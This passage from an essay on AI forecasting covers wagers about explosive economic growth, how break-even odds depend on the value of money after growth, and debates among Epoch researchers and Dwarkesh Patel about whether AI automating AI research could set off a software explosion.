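| Barnett and Caplan | World output exceeds 130% of its previous peak | Start of 2043 | $500 and $2,000, in stock-market value | 20% | Open |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | World output at least quadruples or at least halves, compared with 2024 | End of 2044 | $1,000 and $5,000 | 17% | Open |
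| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen, and Moll with Andrew Ho | US output per person grows at least 15% in a year, relative to its earlier peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 and $240,000 | 20% | Open |

### From odds to beliefs

These break-even probabilities assume that a dollar is worth the same to the bettor whoever wins. That is doubtful for a bet on explosive growth, which might make everybody rich or leave nobody in a position to collect. Let m be the value of a dollar to the bettors after explosive growth, compared with its value in an ordinary world. At four to one, the side predicting growth breaks even at

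p = 1 / (1 + 4m)

If m is 1, the break-even probability is 20 percent. If money is worth half as much after explosive growth, the side predicting growth needs a probability of 33 percent to take the bet, and if money is worth a tenth as much, it needs 71 percent. A skeptic who values money the same way could then profitably bet against growth even while giving it a 30 percent chance or more. But if MacAskill thinks money for AI safety would do twice as much good in a world of explosive growth, he breaks even at 11 percent.

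Caplan chose stock-market value because $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right. This also changes the odds. If the same shares bought three times as much after explosive growth as they would without it, Barnett would break even in purchasing power at a probability of about 8 percent, although the extra purchasing power might matter less to someone already rich.

Another solution is for the skeptic to pay up front. According to comments on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, Caplan has such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan paid at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him a larger sum if the world has not ended by 2030. This works like a loan, so a person who expects catastrophe has to compare the implied interest rate with what a bank would charge.

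Delay matters less when nobody has to deposit money. If Helm-Burger had had to deposit his $1,500, he could have earned at most $500 over almost eight years, or about 3.8 percent a year, which one reader called worse than an index fund. The August 2026 bet requires no deposit. If money earns 5 percent a year above inflation, and MacAskill would collect in 2032 if he won or pay in early 2034 if he lost, his break-even probability falls only from 20 to about 19 percent. The bigger risk over so many years is that somebody cannot or will not pay.

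The events themselves are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about a software explosion. Consider a hypothetical proponent who gives a 50 percent chance to a software explosion by 2032. If it happens, this person thinks there is a 30 percent chance that growth in the US will pass the 15 percent threshold in time. Without it, the chance is 2 percent. The total is

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 16 percent

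so the proponent should bet with Moll. A skeptic might give the explosion only a 5 percent chance but think growth had a 50 percent chance of following it and a 20 percent chance of happening anyway, through broad automation. That comes to about 21.5 percent, so the skeptic should bet with MacAskill. In the fast scenario that Jones presented in May, US growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, which would not be enough to win even if it came seven years earlier.

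A deliberate slowdown could also decide these bets. One person who offered to take the 2022 bet wanted it canceled if the leading laboratories held back development, but the August 2026 terms have no such condition. If governments or companies stopped the most advanced research until 2034, Moll and Ho would probably win, and nobody would learn whether the self-improvement loop works.

Bets are limited evidence of what people expect, because some people bet to make a point. One person who took the 2022 bet said he did so to show that he took his own beliefs seriously, and that he was not predicting a runaway explosion by the deadline. Offers that nobody accepts are even weaker evidence. Barnett was surprised that so few people took his terms, and a reader wondered whether people with short timelines really believed in them. Barnett thought it more likely that they had not realized how easy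 the benchmarks were. The writer Freddie deBoer has offered Scott Alexander a wager on AI, but they have not agreed on a bet.

### Why nobody has bet on the research itself

No bet between a skeptic and a proponent appears to depend on how fast AI research goes, though two offers came fairly close. In one, made during a discussion of the *AI 2027* forecasts, a critic offered to bet on how much computational efficiency had improved since the release of the Chinchilla model in 2022. The critic would have lost the whole stake if someone demonstrated a 60-fold gain, while even the forecasters' slowest case implied a gain of more than a hundredfold. The bet would have tested how much software had improved, which is weak evidence of whether AI was making it improve faster.

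In the other offer, a proponent proposed to take $50,000 immediately and return $75,000 if AI still could not do the job of a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031. The skeptic declined, partly because $50,000 was a large share of his savings. He also expected AI to have automated most software engineering by then and doubted only that explosive growth would follow, so the bet would not have settled their disagreement.

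Erdil and proponents disagree enough that both could expect to gain from a bet. Suppose a proponent gives a 40 percent chance to the tenfold burst of progress that Erdil puts at 10 percent, and Erdil stakes $3 against the proponent's $1 that it won't happen. Erdil would expect to gain $0.60 (0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $3), and so would the proponent (0.4 × $3 − 0.6 × $1).

The harder part is agreeing on who won. Nobody knows the normal rate of software progress with any precision. A 50-fold gain in three months would count as ten times the normal speed if software usually improves threefold a year, but not if it improves tenfold. Much of the evidence would also be inside companies that do not publish it. A panel of judges like the one METR described to its forecasters could help, as could a threshold that nobody would dispute, such as the 100,000-fold gain within a year proposed in the comments on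 Ho's post.

### The Epoch researchers' debates

Narayanan and Kapoor's debates with the *AI 2027* team were mostly about how AI spreads through society. Epoch's researchers have spent more time on the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software, although much of their debate has been about when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

In November 2023, Erdil held a written dialogue about timelines with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had worked on forecasts of transformative AI. Talking with Barnett on Epoch's podcast in early 2025, Erdil recalled that Cotra's timelines were about three times as long as Kokotajlo's, and that his own were about three times as long as Cotra's. He had since found some of his predictions too pessimistic. AI had improved at mathematics about twice as fast as he expected. He had also thought it might take ten years for a leading company to earn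 $30 billion or $100 billion a year, and now thought this would happen around 2028 or 2029.

Barnett argued that because new evidence had kept moving Erdil's forecast in the same direction, Erdil should move it further now, since a good forecast should be as likely to turn out too early as too late. Erdil answered that he had not changed his mind often enough to show a bias. He added that before he studied AI, he might have given a median of 200 years until growth reached 30 percent a year. That doesn't help his case much, since it is another move toward earlier dates. He did count GPT-4.5, which disappointed him, as evidence for later dates.

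Erdil's timelines kept getting shorter. His median for AI that can do any job people could do remotely was 40 years in the 2023 dialogue and about 30 in the conversation with Barnett. In April 2025, he told Patel that he expected a complete replacement for remote workers around 2045, 20 years away. The questions differed slightly, but the trend supports Barnett's criticism. It suggests that AI could do the research sooner than Erdil estimates, but leaves open what happens once it does.

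Erdil and Barnett mostly agreed about the loop, so nobody in that conversation defended a software explosion. Barnett said that a shortage of experiments seems to hold back much software progress. Erdil compared adding researchers to adding generals. The Duke of Wellington supposedly said that Napoleon's leadership was worth 40,000 soldiers, but ten Napoleons in one army would not be worth 400,000. The comparison leaves out that ten research teams can work on ten different ideas, whereas an army can follow only one plan. It still holds in one respect, because each team would need chips as each general would need an army.

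Erdil also said that doubling the world's researchers, data and equipment would not necessarily double the speed of research, because two people thinking for a day may achieve less than one person thinking for two days. Forethought's model already allows for this by setting λ below 1.

Erdil thought it more than 80 percent likely that about a trillion words of the right training data, showing AI making plans and carrying them out, could easily be enough to give existing models the practical competence they lacked. He was unsure how to generate the data and what it would cost, which nobody could yet say. Barnett proposed recording people at work, training a model until it sometimes succeeded, and then training it further on its own successes. Erdil called this probably the most promising approach he could see. His views here could help proponents, because a system that produces its own training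 data is one way for AI to improve AI software.

Patel put the case for a software explosion more directly when he interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu in April 2025. He argued that better software makes both experiments and AI researchers cheaper to run. Besiroglu guessed that running a model of a given capability had become about a hundred times cheaper since the first GPT-4. Patel also expected AI companies to have ten times as much compute by 2027, so his argument was partly about software and hardware growing together.

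Besiroglu said that the logic seemed fine but that the evidence did not clearly support an acceleration, even if researchers' effort was all that mattered. He also gave reasons to think that compute mattered. Companies with many chips produce most of the important innovations, while universities with few chips produce less. Many of the innovations are also about using hardware well. The Transformer made it easier to do many calculations at once, and FlashAttention later made one of its main steps run faster on existing chips.

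Patel was not convinced that the link was causal. He pointed out that OpenAI started with much less compute than Google DeepMind but overtook it because it had a clearer vision and concentrated its efforts. Erdil replied that this fits his view, because if a company needs both good researchers and chips, it can fall behind by wasting its chips as well as by lacking them.

The hardest evidence for Erdil and Besiroglu to answer was an informal survey that Kokotajlo had described to Patel. Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much they would slow down with one-thirtieth of their compute. He chose that fraction because an AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person but uses the same chips has one-thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought. The researchers said they would make about a third of their normal progress. At that rate, an AI thinking 30 times as fast would make research about ten times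 as fast.

That is well above the ceilings of 2.5 and 5 that come from an elasticity of 0.7. To fit the researchers' answer at that elasticity, compute would need a weight of only about 0.18, which would raise the ceiling to about 50. At an elasticity of exactly 1, their answer implies a weight of about 0.32, since 30^0.32 is roughly 3. Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 would instead leave the researchers with about a tenth of their normal progress. If Ho and Whitfill's calculation used a weight of 0.32, r on fixed chips would rise from 0.32 to about 0.75, and the loop would still fade, but much more slowly.

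Erdil replied that each researcher was imagining losing compute while everyone else kept theirs. That researcher could still use discoveries that others make with more chips. Nobody knows what would happen if the whole industry had 30 times less compute. This is a good reason not to take the answer literally, but it gives no reason to prefer an elasticity as low as 0.7. Besiroglu asked companies to publish what they have learned from giving teams different amounts of compute and staff. He did not expect this to settle the question either, because companies rarely vary these amounts enough.

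Patel's last piece of evidence was a highly paid AI researcher who said that AI saved him four to eight hours a week on familiar work and 24 to 36 hours on unfamiliar work. Erdil doubted that research had accelerated that much, because he could not see it in the data. He may well have been right at the time, since the interview took place during the period that METR later used as the slower baseline for measuring Anthropic's acceleration.

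Erdil accepted a version of Patel's scenario that includes hardware. Patel imagined a desert city, modeled on the Chinese manufacturing center of Shenzhen, where robot factories build more robot factories. Erdil found this "much more plausible than a software-only singularity", since feedback becomes stronger when chips and data grow along with software. He still thought the city would struggle by itself, because chipmaking depends on materials and suppliers from all over the world.
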